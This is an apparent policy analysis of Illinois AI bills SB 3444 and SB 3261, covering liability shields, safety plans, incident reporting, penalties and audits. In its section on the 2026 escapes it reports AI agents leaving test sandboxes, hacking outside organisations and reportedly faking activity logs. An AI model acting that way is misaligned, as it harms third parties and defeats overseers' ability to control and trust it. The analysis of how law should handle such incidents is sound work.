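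SB 3444 did focus on the gravest risks, as OpenAI claimed, since it applied only to the most powerful models and the largest disasters. Legislators in California and New York made a similar choice, which is sensible because it spares smaller companies the paperwork. But those states placed duties on developers for these risks, whereas SB 3444 offered developers protection from lawsuits. The bill would have made people safer only if the documents it required prevented more harm than the threat of lawsuits it removed. That is hard to believe, because California and New York already required large developers to publish much the same documents.

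OpenAI's argument about access is less developed. Its quoted statements do not explain how the bill would have helped anyone in Illinois use AI, but the reasoning is presumably that a developer facing enormous judgments might delay or withhold a useful model. Ramakrishnan takes that concern seriously as an argument against strict liability. The concern has less force against negligence, because a developer that takes reasonable care can release its model without being liable.

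The shield could even have hurt the businesses Radice mentioned. It protected only developers, so after a disaster the victims would have had more reason to sue the company that deployed the model. If insurers exclude AI from their policies, as CSIS describes, that company might have had to pay from its own funds. The effect would probably have been small, since few businesses plan for disasters of this size, but it counts against OpenAI's argument.

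A better defence of the shield is that immunity might have made developers more candid about dangerous capabilities, since plaintiffs can currently use such disclosures against them. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a similar exchange in her 2025 federal bill, the RISE Act. VentureBeat's *Senator’s RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* describes the bill as "transparency as the price of limited liability" and quotes her view that predictable standards encourage safer development.

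Exchanging liability protection for transparency makes more sense in the RISE Act than it did in Illinois. The RISE Act concerned professionals who use AI in their work, and a professional who learns how a developer tested a tool can decide when not to trust it. Reading a transparency report would not protect someone from a nerve agent attack. SB 3444 also gave developers only a weak reason to be candid, because it kept liability for recklessness, and a plaintiff would use a published admission that a model is dangerous to prove that the company knew.

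OpenAI mainly argued for consistency. According to MultiState, its "reverse federalism" argument was that matching state laws can serve as a de facto national standard while Congress does nothing. A company that has to satisfy fifty slightly different laws may well spend money on lawyers that it could have spent on safety. SB 3444's alternative ways to qualify addressed that concern, since they could have saved developers from writing separate documents for Illinois.

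The shield itself would have made Illinois law less consistent with California's and New York's, since neither state gives developers immunity in exchange for publishing. There was also no federal frontier-safety law to harmonise with. The White House had published a policy framework in March 2026, but PPC Land notes that it consisted of recommendations to Congress. The framework also said that states should not regulate AI development at all, since it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon", so a state bill regulating development could hardly be consistent with it.

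Tolomia points out that no federal law settles who is responsible if an AI system causes a large-scale disaster, and PPC Land presents SB 3444 as a response to a gap in the statutes. Ordinary negligence law already applies to victims' claims, but it is uncertain how courts would apply it to AI developers. SB 3444 would have reduced that uncertainty by deciding most of the hard cases in the developers' favour.

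### OpenAI's account in May

In the week of 11 May, Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate written testimony that Transformer obtained and Miller reproduces. Niedermeyer wrote, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," and said OpenAI had testified for the bill because it contributed to a coordinated approach to frontier safety and a path toward national standards. The company had been "silent" on the safe harbor, and "some took it as an endorsement of a no liability framework". By then OpenAI and Anthropic had both endorsed SB 315, which had no such safe harbor.

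Some evidence supports this account. Reporters quoted arguments about consistency between states from Niedermeyer's April testimony, but none about liability. Lehane did not ask for immunity in his 2025 letter to Governor Newsom either. An OpenAI spokesperson told Politico in April that the company would work with states, including Illinois, toward a framework with penalties similar to those in California and New York. SB 3444 had no such penalties, so OpenAI may already have expected the bill to change.

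The structure of the bill makes the account harder to accept. Without the safe harbor, a developer that published no safety documents would have broken no rule and faced no penalty, and the clauses on European and federal commitments would have had no purpose. OpenAI could have wanted a different bill that called for the same documents and imposed real duties, but it could not easily have supported the rest of this one while having no view on the safe harbor.

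OpenAI also had earlier chances to clear up the misunderstanding. WIRED's 9 April report was about the shield, and Radice responded to it by saying, "We support approaches like this". Politico and Fortune then asked OpenAI about the bill, which critics were attacking for its liability rule. In the replies they published, OpenAI repeated its support for transparency and consistent rules and did not reject the shield. Cutinello describes SB 3444 as OpenAI's own initiative, which makes it less likely that the company had overlooked the main clause.

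Transformer wrote that OpenAI appeared to be backtracking and may have "seen which way the wind is blowing". A commenter on Miller's post offered a kinder explanation, that bills often start with best-case language to leave room for negotiation. Cunningham's email fits that explanation, which would explain why OpenAI tolerated the shield but not why it waited a month to tell the Senate that it didn't want one. Most likely, OpenAI was content to have the shield in the bill until it became an embarrassment. The public record does not establish whether OpenAI asked for the shield.

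### Public opinion and the Secure AI Project's poll

The political mood in Illinois was against the liability shield, and other bills in the same session would have made it easier to sue AI companies. EPIC (2026), a privacy advocacy group, testified in early May for House Bill 5044, which would have treated chatbots as products and allowed courts to hold their providers strictly liable for the harm they cause. That bill was aimed at injuries to individual users, so the legislature could in theory have passed both it and SB 3444. A family could then have recovered damages for one death without proving fault, while the families of a hundred people killed with a model's help might have recovered nothing even after proving negligence.

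Opponents of SB 3444 also cited a poll. Wisor told WIRED, as quoted by PPC Land, that the Secure AI Project had asked people in Illinois "whether they think AI companies should be exempt from liability" and that 90 percent were opposed. Wisor was paraphrasing the question, and the quoted remark doesn't include the number of people polled or how they were found.

The number of respondents is probably the smallest of these problems. Even a random sample of 100 people would have a margin of error of about six percentage points, which leaves a huge majority. How the pollster chose the respondents matters more, because a large sample can still be unrepresentative. The wording matters too. Asking whether companies "should be exempt from liability" suggests a complete exemption, which few people would probably support for any industry. SB 3444's exemption was narrower and came with conditions. A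 question that explained them, and OpenAI's reasons for them, might well have drawn less opposition.

The Secure AI Project, which sponsored the Illinois poll, campaigns for AI safety legislation and so had an interest in the result. That doesn't make the result false, but an advocacy group is more likely to publicise a poll that helps its case. The group also comments on polling in other states. In July, GBH's *Most Mass. voters support proposed AI regulations now up for debate* (2026) quoted Andrew Doris, by then the group's policy director, on a Massachusetts survey. Respondents generally supported nine proposed rules, including reporting urgent safety problems within 24 hours, protecting employees who report such problems and fining companies up to $1 million per violation. Doris said that people feel "a little powerless" about AI and want to use what power they have through their elected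 representatives.

In a separate survey, AI Policy Institute's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm*, 73 percent of voters agreed that AI companies should be held liable for harms from the technology they create. This question was broader, and only the Secure AI Project's poll was limited to Illinois, so the two results are not directly comparable. Together they still make it very likely that most Illinois voters would have disliked the shield, though 90 percent may overstate how many would have opposed the bill as Cunningham wrote it. Neither pollster asked people to choose between negligence and recklessness, the choice SB 3444 put to the legislature.

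## What SB 3261 would have required, and how it would have been enforced

SB 3261, which Anthropic supported, would have placed duties directly on AI companies without changing liability law. According to the Illinois General Assembly text, it would have required safety plans and incident reports, and banned the largest developers from using or releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The state Attorney General could have sued companies that broke these rules. The bill would have taken effect on 1 January 2027.

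### Which companies it covered

Most of the duties would have applied to large frontier developers, meaning those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. A company would have counted as a frontier developer as soon as it started training a model it intended to train with more than 10^26 operations, so some duties could have begun before training ended. The bill would have exempted universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. If a developer sold all its rights in a model, the buyer would have become that model's frontier developer.

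The bill also covered large chatbot providers, defined as companies that offer a chatbot in Illinois with at least a million monthly users, that minors are likely to use, and whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, is at least $25 million. The revenue does not have to come from the chatbot, and the text does not require the million users to live in Illinois. OpenAI, which offers ChatGPT, would almost certainly have belonged to both groups.

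By the start of 2028 and every year afterward, the Attorney General would have had to review recent evidence and could have updated the definitions of covered models and companies. This was a sensible answer to Newsom's complaint about fixed computing thresholds. When changing a definition, the Attorney General would have had to consider whether companies could tell in advance that the rules applied to them and whether outsiders could verify this, which is hard to do with the 10^26 threshold.

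### What the safety plan had to describe

The safety plan covered much of the same subject matter as the protocol in SB 3444: thresholds for spotting dangerous capabilities, mitigations, cybersecurity and incident response. It differed mostly in how firmly it would have bound the company.

| | Protocol in SB 3444 | Plan in SB 3261 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a large developer publish one? | No, but it needs one to qualify for the shield in the ordinary way | Yes |
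| How much detail? | A "high-level summary" | A description "in detail" |
| Use of outside assessors | Whether and how the developer uses them | How the developer uses them |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | Not on the list | On the list |
| How long must the developer follow it? | Until it releases the model | For as long as the Act applies to it |
| Minimum standard | None | The plan must be able to prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk |

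A developer's internal use of its models matters because the developer usually has them months before the public does. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, expect the models inside a company to be more capable than any on the market in most cases, and sometimes to run with fewer safeguards. SB 3261 would have required the plan to cover two risks of internal use in particular: that a model gets around the company's oversight, and that the company uses a model for AI research in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

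The plan also had to describe how the company used national and international standards, when it would update the plan, and which internal governance practices would ensure that staff followed it. A company that made a material change had to publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. This deadline is a weakness, because a developer could have relaxed its plan, released a model a week later and published the new plan three weeks after that. The developer would still have had to meet the minimum standard throughout, but outsiders could not have checked the new plan before the release.

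By the time a developer deployed a new or substantially modified frontier model, it would have had to publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results, the extent of outside involvement and the other steps it had taken under the plan. It could have put this information in a system card, the report that many developers already publish with a new model.

The bill would have allowed redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. A company would have had to describe what kind of information it had removed and why, as far as it safely could, and keep the unredacted version for five years. An auditor would have assessed each year whether the redactions were reasonable.

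### Duties that went beyond disclosure

SB 3261 would have regulated what large frontier developers do as well as what they publish, despite the word "transparency" in its title. Section 15(b) requires a plan that would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk if carried out successfully. Section 15(e) requires "appropriate safeguards" against such risk by the time a model is deployed. Section 15(f) bans a developer from using or deploying a model if doing so would pose such a risk.

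A company that published a weak plan and followed it perfectly would have satisfied SB 3444 but violated section 15(b) of SB 3261. The ban in section 15(f) would have applied even if the plan looked adequate. It would have covered use as well as deployment, so a developer could not have avoided it by using a dangerous model only internally. It would not have covered training, which is reasonable because a developer often cannot know what a model can do until it has trained it.

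The practical effect of all three rules would have depended on the terms "catastrophic risk" and "unreasonable", but the bill defines only the first. A catastrophic risk has to be foreseeable and material, and involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Section 45 excludes losses in share value, so an AI failure that caused only stock market losses, even of billions of dollars, would not have counted.

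The incident must also happen in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. The nerve-agent attack that kills 60 people, which was too small for SB 3444's shield, is large enough for SB 3261. A $2 billion cyberattack that criminals direct themselves falls outside both bills, unless the model evades its developer's or user's control.

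The bill makes exceptions for lawful federal government activity, for harm from a larger software system if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, and for information that anyone could find in similar form without an AI model. A developer whose model repeated a published textbook would therefore have had a good defence, but a court might have struggled to decide whether a model that explained the same material step by step was giving similar information or expert help.

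A court would probably have borrowed the meaning of "unreasonable" from negligence law and compared the size and likelihood of the harm with the cost of preventing it. In the earlier example, where a $20 million test prevents an expected $50 million of harm, releasing the model without the test looks unreasonable. Unlike a plaintiff in a negligence suit, who must already have been harmed, the Attorney General could have sued over a dangerous release before it hurt anyone.

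But the Attorney General's office would have had to know that the release was dangerous. The bill did not require developers to get approval for a model or submit it for testing, so the company would have been the first to judge the model's risk. Scientists disagree about how likely AI catastrophes are, and a company with its own experts and test results could have defended almost any decision that was not plainly careless. The ban would have been easiest to enforce against a developer whose own assessment had found an unacceptable risk.

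Section 15(e) also has a drafting problem. It requires both safeguards and published summaries, but then says that a developer that publishes "the information described in this subsection" in a larger document is "deemed in compliance with this subsection". Read literally, this would let a developer satisfy the safeguards requirement by publishing a system card. The sentence was almost certainly meant to cover only the publishing requirement, and section 15(f) would still have applied, but a developer could have argued for the literal reading.

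### Children and chatbots

Cutinello reported that Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project testified at the April hearing that at least seven families had sued AI companies after their children died by suicide following conversations with chatbots. SB 3261 would have required large chatbot providers to explain in their plans how they assess and reduce such risks and how they use outside assessors. Before or when putting a new or substantially modified model into its chatbot, a provider would have had to publish summaries of its child-safety assessments. It would also have had to report a child's death or bodily injury to the Attorney General within 15 days of discovering that the incident qualified.

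The bill defines a child safety risk as the risk that a chatbot, in conversation with a minor, will behave in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress if a human had done it. This standard could be difficult to apply to a real conversation. An adult who encourages a teenager they know to be suicidal is clearly reckless, but it is harder to say what a human would have known if the teenager had mentioned suicide once, three weeks and several hundred messages earlier.

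The child-safety duties were weaker than those for catastrophic risk. A provider would have had to publish a child-safety plan and comply with it, but the bill had no child-safety version of the three rules in sections 15(b), (e) and (f). The plan therefore did not have to be good enough to prevent unreasonable risk to children, and the bill would not have banned a provider from operating a chatbot that posed such a risk. Providers would have had to assess the risk of severe emotional distress, but such distress was a reportable incident only if the child was also physically hurt.

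A more serious gap in the definition is that a child safety risk can come only from "a frontier developer's foundation model" in a chatbot that the same developer operates. A company that built a companion app on somebody else's model, or on a smaller model of its own, would have had no child safety risks under the bill's definition, whatever its chatbot said to children. It would still have had to publish a plan, but it would have had no child safety risks to assess and no child safety incidents to report.

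That is very unlikely to have been the intention. The $25 million threshold suggests that Edly-Allen wanted to reach companies much smaller than the frontier developers, and an app like the one in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* is an obvious target. A court might have read the definition generously, because the duties on chatbot providers would otherwise make little sense for most companies of that size. The wording is clear, though. A one-line amendment could have corrected it, but the Attorney General could not have done so by rule, because "child safety risk" is not among the definitions that the bill let that office update.

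### Misleading statements, regular reports and whistleblowers

Section 15(g) would have banned large developers and chatbot providers from making materially false or misleading statements, including misleading omissions, about the risks the bill covered, how they managed those risks, or whether they were following their plans. It exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. This would have protected an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong, but not a company that announced it had completed a safety test when it had not.

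Large frontier developers would also have had to send the Attorney General a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use at least every three months. California has a similar rule, but a developer there can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the state in writing, according to *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, a page from Cal OES, the state's emergency office. The Illinois summaries would have been confidential, but the Attorney General could have shared them with the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government.

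That freedom to share would have been useful. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict such sharing, because a warning about national security is of little use to a state agency that cannot act on it. They also warn that companies have an incentive to assess less if the law requires them to report assessments but sets no minimum standard of thoroughness. SB 3261 would have partly addressed that problem. A developer would have had to describe in its plan how it assessed internal use and then follow the plan, so it could not have skipped the assessments, but it would have decided how thorough they were.

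Section 30 would have barred frontier developers and large chatbot providers from using contracts or policies to stop employees from making disclosures protected by the state's existing Whistleblower Act. Large frontier developers would also have had to let employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. Employees who did so would have received monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors would have seen the reports at least every quarter, except for any report that accused them. Such reports could have revealed problems that no published document mentioned, especially in a company whose managers preferred not to hear about them.

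### Whether the 2026 escapes would have been reportable

Frontier developers of any size had 15 days from discovery to report a "critical safety incident" to the Attorney General. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they had 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The bill defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

- somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters or steals them, or the developer releases them by accident;
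- a catastrophic risk becomes reality, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in property damage;
- a loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury, or "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk";
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates the same increase in risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour.

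The definition is broader than those in force elsewhere. Arnold and Llerena find that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require actual harm for three of their four kinds of incident. California chose this deliberately, since a State Assembly analysis lists among the changes to SB 53 a narrowing of certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm". In SB 3261, only the mass-casualty category always requires harm. The theft of a model's weights would have triggered a report even if nobody had yet misused them.

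Two disclosures in July 2026 show how much the wording matters. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on two of its models, one of them unreleased, had left an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three cases, each involving a different organisation, in which a Claude model had reached the internet during an evaluation and gained unauthorised access to the organisation's real systems.

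SB 3261 would not yet have been in effect, but its definition can be applied to these events. The table assumes that the models exceeded 10^26 operations, which is likely for the newest ones.

| Kind of incident | OpenAI's disclosure | Anthropic's three cases |
|---|---|---|
| Access to or theft of model weights | No | No |
| Mass casualties or $1 billion in damage | No | No |
| Loss of control that shows increased catastrophic risk | Arguably yes | Possibly, but a weaker case |
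| Deception that shows increased catastrophic risk | Arguably yes | Probably not |

The bill does not define "loss of control", but agents that leave their test environment and attack an outside company without being told to would seem to fit any ordinary meaning. Anthropic could have disputed that its cases qualified. According to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026), it said that its models had done what the evaluation asked, mostly while misjudging whether their environment was real, and that it saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The Attorney General could have replied that a developer whose model is inside a stranger's network has lost control of it, even if the model got there by mistake. Anthropic's account answers a charge of deception much better than it answers a charge of losing control.

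OpenAI's case for denying deception weakened over the summer. In July, Arnold and Llerena noted that public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. A later investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

Sources also disagree about whether the evaluation exception applies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads SB 53 as expressly excluding the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. The wording supports them, because the exception covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, not whether they would deceive the company. SB 3261's version of the exception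 does not apply to loss of control.

The hardest requirement to meet is "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face breach met it, because the breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion. They also point out that nearly every improvement in AI capabilities increases the potential for harm. But the bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes unsupervised cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and OpenAI's agents had done both. That seems fairly good evidence of increased risk, even though the damage was small.

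Under SB 3261, OpenAI's incident could well have been reportable, and the Attorney General would not have had to prove deception. California's law, SB 53, is narrower. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency office, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. According to Mission Local, SB 53 did not cover the later disclosures by Anthropic and Meta either.

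Anthropic would have met the 15-day deadline. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, according to Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies*. A report would have been due by 8 August, and Anthropic published its account on 30 July. But because the deadline runs from discovery, a company that does not look for incidents has nothing to report. Anthropic's earliest incident dated from April, and the company began its review only after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's deadline is less certain because it acknowledged having detected irregular activity in May, and a court might have had to decide whether that counted as discovering an incident.

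Even a timely report might have added little, because the bill requires only the date, the reasons the event qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. Both companies voluntarily published more than that. Munis described the reporting system as a way to inform legislators and the public, but the text only allows the Attorney General to pass reports to public officials and does not require anyone to publish them. The system would have been most useful for incidents that a company would prefer not to disclose.

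### What a violation would have cost

Only the Attorney General could have sued a company for penalties under the bill. Penalties would have depended on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation for a large frontier developer and $50,000 for a large chatbot provider. Each cap is 0.2 percent of the revenue threshold for its category, which is $500 million for developers and $25 million for chatbot providers. The largest developers earn far more than $500 million, so the percentage would have been smaller for them.

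The $1 million cap is even smaller compared with the disasters the bill was meant to prevent, at a tenth of one percent of $1 billion in damage. In the earlier example, a developer certain to be fined $1 million would still have saved money by skipping the $20 million test. Fines alone would have justified the cost of the test only if skipping it led to at least 20 separate violations, each certain to be caught and fined the maximum.

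The bill does not define what counts as a single violation, so the total penalty could have risen. A reckless release might have broken sections 15(b), (e) and (f) together, for a total of $3 million, and a court might have counted each day or each misleading statement as a separate violation. California also set a low cap. The California analysis shows that legislators there reduced SB 53's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, while New York's 2025 text kept $10 million for a first violation.

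The penalties would also have applied unevenly. A frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue would have had to report critical safety incidents, but section 40 sets no penalty for such a developer unless it was also a large chatbot provider. A start-up could therefore have hidden the theft of its model's weights without risking a fine under the bill. The $1 million cap applies to a large frontier developer that "violates this Act", not just its duties on catastrophic risk, so a large developer that also runs a chatbot, such as OpenAI, could probably have faced the higher cap for breaking a child-safety rule.

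The bill also doesn't mention court orders to stop a violation. This matters most for section 15(f), because a ban on deploying a catastrophically risky model is of limited use if the developer can pay a fine and keep deploying it. The Attorney General might have been able to seek an injunction under other law, but the bill should have provided for one explicitly.

Industry was more worried about the cost of complying. Jarrett Catlin of TechNet, a technology trade group, told the April hearing that Illinois risked becoming a "compliance outlier" and that companies might leave the state. SB 3261 went further than California's law in several respects, so the first part of that objection is fair. But the bill allowed the Attorney General to accept compliance with a federal or another state's rule in place of an Illinois one if that rule was substantially equivalent or more protective. Companies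 would still have had to report incidents to Illinois if they had reported them only to another state. This provision was more careful than the alternative routes in SB 3444, which did not require the other regime to be as protective.

### What victims could have done

With penalties this low, most of the financial pressure on a developer would still have come from lawsuits by victims. SB 3261 contains no liability shield and creates no express right for victims to sue over violations, so ordinary tort law would still have applied. Unlike New York's 2025 text, the bill has no clause preserving existing rights to sue, but it hardly needed one because nothing in it takes those rights away.

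Illinois courts can sometimes infer a right to sue that a statute does not mention, as the state supreme court explained in *Metzger v. DaRosa*, a case about retaliation against state employees. One of the four factors judges consider is whether victims would otherwise lack an adequate remedy. That factor counted against the plaintiff in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Rice v. Marathon Petroleum Corporation* (2024). She had been seriously injured in her condominium after gasoline leaked from an underground tank more than a mile away, and she argued that the state's rules on such tanks gave her a strict liability claim. The lower courts rejected this because she could sue for negligence, and the supreme court agreed that the statute gave her no right to sue, according to the law firm HeplerBroom's summary, *Illinois Supreme Court Affirms No Private Rights of Action Exist*. The same factor would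 have counted against victims of an AI disaster, so courts would probably have found that SB 3261 gave them no right to sue either.

They could still have used a violation as evidence in a negligence suit. Illinois Courts' *Statutory Violations*, a chapter of the state's model jury instructions, explains that breaking a law designed to protect life or property is "prima facie evidence" of negligence, which is enough to support a finding of negligence unless the defendant answers it. The defendant can answer by showing that it acted reasonably in the circumstances despite the violation. The jury weighs the violation along with everything else. Illinois Courts' *Cumulative Changes to the Illinois Pattern Jury Instructions* lists a November 2026 revision of the main instruction, but the rule itself comes from state supreme court decisions, including *Davis v. Marathon Oil* in 1976.

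Three conditions apply. The victim must belong to the group the law was meant to protect, the injury must be of the kind it was meant to prevent, and the violation must have helped cause that injury. Families of people killed in a nerve-agent attack could probably have met all three if the developer had skipped a chemical-weapons test it had promised in its plan and the test would have revealed the danger. A report filed five days late would have helped them little, because the delay would not have caused the attack. If the attack had killed only 20 people, the developer might have argued that a law about catastrophes was not meant to prevent it. If the families had lost that argument, they would have lost a piece of evidence but could still have sued for negligence, unlike under SB 3444.

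Illinois judges are not supposed to give this instruction about standards that lack the force of law, such as a company's voluntary promises. SB 3261 would also have made safety plans more useful to plaintiffs by requiring developers to comply with them, so breaking a promise in a plan would have violated a statute. A cautious company might have responded by promising less, but section 15(b) would still have required its plan to be capable of preventing unreasonable catastrophic risk. A developer that followed its plan would have had some evidence of reasonable care.

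In cases involving harm to children, SB 3261 would also have penalised breaches of its own rules, not the harm itself. Some press coverage got this wrong. Munis wrote in Fortune that AI developers "would be held liable" under the bill if their model caused a child severe emotional distress, death or bodily injury. That list comes from the bill's definition of a child safety risk, which determines what companies must assess and describe in their plans. If a chatbot contributed to a child's death, a provider that had followed its plan, made no misleading statements and reported the death on time would have owed no penalty. A provider that ignored its plan could have owed one even if no child was hurt, and the bill would not have given any of the money to a victim's family.

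The family could still have sued for negligence or product liability, as parents were already doing, and could have used any relevant violation as evidence. A separate bill, Sen. Sue Rezin's SB 3368, aimed to make companies liable when a chatbot's incorrect or dangerous information causes physical or financial harm. Rezin, a Republican, also co-sponsored SB 3261, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026).

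## The yearly outside audit in SB 3261

The Attorney General could have penalised a company for breaking its safety plan only after learning of the breach, and most of the evidence would have been inside the company. Section 35 of SB 3261 would therefore have required every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor each year. The auditor would have had wide access to the company's records, but the company would have chosen the auditor and could have kept the report from the public.

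### What the auditor had to report

At least once every calendar year, a large frontier developer had to retain "a reputable third-party auditor" to write a report assessing:

- whether the developer had complied with its safety plan, and any instances in which it had not;
- any parts of the plan that were too unclear for the auditor to tell;
- whether the developer's redactions were reasonable, and whether any of its statements "may be false or misleading".

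The rule on unclear plans matters because the easiest way to pass an audit is to write a vague plan. If a plan promises only "appropriate testing", no auditor can show that the company broke the promise. Section 35 would have required the auditor to record the vagueness. That record could have helped show that the plan itself violated section 15(a), which required it to describe the company's methods "in detail".

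The rule on misleading statements was broad. It covered "any statements" by the developer, which, read literally, includes blog posts and executives' interviews as well as the documents the bill required. The auditor also needed to find only that a statement *may* be misleading, a lower standard than the Attorney General would have had to meet to win a penalty.

The audit did not cover the bill's duties to report incidents on time, protect whistleblowers and keep dangerous models off the market, except where the company had also promised them in its plan. An auditor who found an unreported theft of model weights would have had to mention it only if the company had broken its plan or said something misleading. That would often have been the case, since the plan had to describe how the company responds to incidents.

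Under SB 3261, a developer had to hire an auditor in each calendar year, but the bill set no deadline for the report and did not specify what period it should cover. A company could have held one audit in January 2027 and the next in December 2028, almost two years apart.

### What the auditor could see, and who could see the report

The developer had to give the auditor everything it had produced to comply with the bill and "any other materials reasonably necessary" for the assessment. That wording clearly covers internal documents and probably covers test logs and code. It may not cover interviews with staff or permission to run the model, because neither is obviously a "material".

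Interviews would have mattered because an auditor who only read files could have missed shortcuts that staff had not written down. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, include staff interviews among the sources a reviewer could use. They also cite research suggesting that employees may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior management.

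The bill named nobody to settle disputes over what was "reasonably necessary". If the company denied an auditor access, the auditor could have recorded the refusal in the report or resigned. The Attorney General could have sued the company over the refusal, but only if somebody told the office about it.

Section 35(d) required the auditor to employ or contract at least one person with expertise in corporate compliance and one with technical expertise in foundation model safety. This was sensible, because a compliance specialist knows how to trace who approved a decision and a technical specialist can tell whether a test was any good. Homewood and colleagues similarly suggest pairing a Big Four accounting firm with a firm that evaluates AI models. But a minimum of one person of each kind is very low for auditing a company with several models and thousands of employees.

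The bill required the developer to keep the report for five years and let the Attorney General inspect the unredacted version on request. Since every large developer would have had a report each year, the office could have routinely asked for all of them without suspecting anyone. But it would have had to ask, because neither the auditor nor the company had a duty to alert the state, even if the audit found a serious violation.

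The bill also left unclear what the Attorney General could do with an alarming audit report besides sue. Section 20 let the office pass certain documents to other officials, but audit reports were not among them. Although the bill did not forbid sharing the reports, a company could have argued that the omission was deliberate.

SB 3261 gave the public no right to see the audit report. Another bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Protocol Act*, has a nearly identical audit clause but requires the developer to publish the report within 90 days of its completion. That bill lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets and public safety, so they could have published the report without revealing dangerous information. It has no rule on the auditor's expertise, but lawmakers could easily have combined the two bills' audit clauses.

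Without publication, customers and insurers could not have used the audit to compare companies. Victims of a disaster might have been able to use it, because a court could probably have ordered the developer to produce the report in a negligence suit. A finding that the developer had ignored its own plan would have greatly helped their case. That risk gives companies a good reason to take audits seriously, but also a reason to hire an auditor who writes mild reports.

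### A shortened biological-weapons test

Suppose a large developer promises in its plan to test every new frontier model before release to find out whether it helps untrained people plan a biological weapon. The test has 200 tasks and takes two weeks. In 2027 the developer releases three models and runs the full test on two of them. In October, with a competitor about to release a similar model, managers cut the test for the third to 60 tasks over three days. The model scores below the plan's danger threshold, and the company releases it. The company states in the model's system card that it completed the biological-weapons test described in its plan.

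An auditor who arrived in December would have had a right to the plan, the unredacted system card and the test results. Comparing the three sets of results would have revealed the shortcut, because the third has 60 entries and the others have 200 each. The messages in which managers approved the change would probably also have counted as reasonably necessary.

What the auditor then reported would have depended on how the company had worded its promise.

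| The plan promises | Finding on the third release |
|---|---|
| A test of 200 tasks before every release | Noncompliance |
| "Our standard biological-weapons test" before every release | Noncompliance if internal documents define the standard test; otherwise too unclear to tell |
| "Appropriate testing for biological risks" | Too unclear to tell |

Under the specific promise, the system card is false and the auditor should have flagged it. The card is harder to call false under the vaguest promise, though it might still mislead readers who assumed that all three models had taken the same test. If the company had blacked out parts of the card, the auditor would also have assessed those redactions. It is reasonable to hide the content of the tasks, which might help somebody build a weapon, but much harder to defend hiding the number of tasks.

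The auditor would not have had to judge whether the third model was dangerous, whether 60 tasks were enough to find out, or whether the danger threshold made sense. An auditor who thought the full 200-task test was worthless would not have been required to report that. The company would not have had to rerun the test or withdraw the model after a bad report.

If the Attorney General had asked for the report, he could have sought up to $1 million for breaking the plan and up to another $1 million for the misleading card. If he had not asked, the report could have stayed on file for five years. If the developer had already finished its 2027 audit in June, the model released in October would not have been audited until the next one, which could have started as late as December 2028, fourteen months after the model went on sale.

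The example also assumes that the company's records are honest. A developer that invented the missing 140 results might well have fooled the auditor. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) divide audits into four levels of assurance. They write that only the highest level can rule out significant deception by the audited company, and in January 2026 they considered the top two levels not yet feasible. Section 35 did not specify a level, and an audit based mainly on the company's own documents would have been near the bottom of their scale.

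### Which companies, and which part of the plan

The audit requirement applied only to large frontier developers, though some news reports described it as applying to AI developers in general. The company behind an app with two million teenage users and $30 million in revenue would have had to publish a child-safety plan, but the bill would not have required an outside auditor to check whether the company followed it.

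There is a reasonable argument for exempting small companies. Homewood and colleagues point out that some of the costs of a review do not shrink with its scope, such as the time senior managers spend negotiating terms and lawyers spend overseeing disclosure. But the bill also exempted a chatbot company with hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, which could have afforded a modest review.

SB 3261 doesn't make clear whether the audit would have covered the child-safety part of the plan for a company that is both a large frontier developer and a large chatbot provider, such as OpenAI. The bill defines a "public safety and child protection plan", but section 35 refers twice to a "public safety plan", a term the bill never defines.

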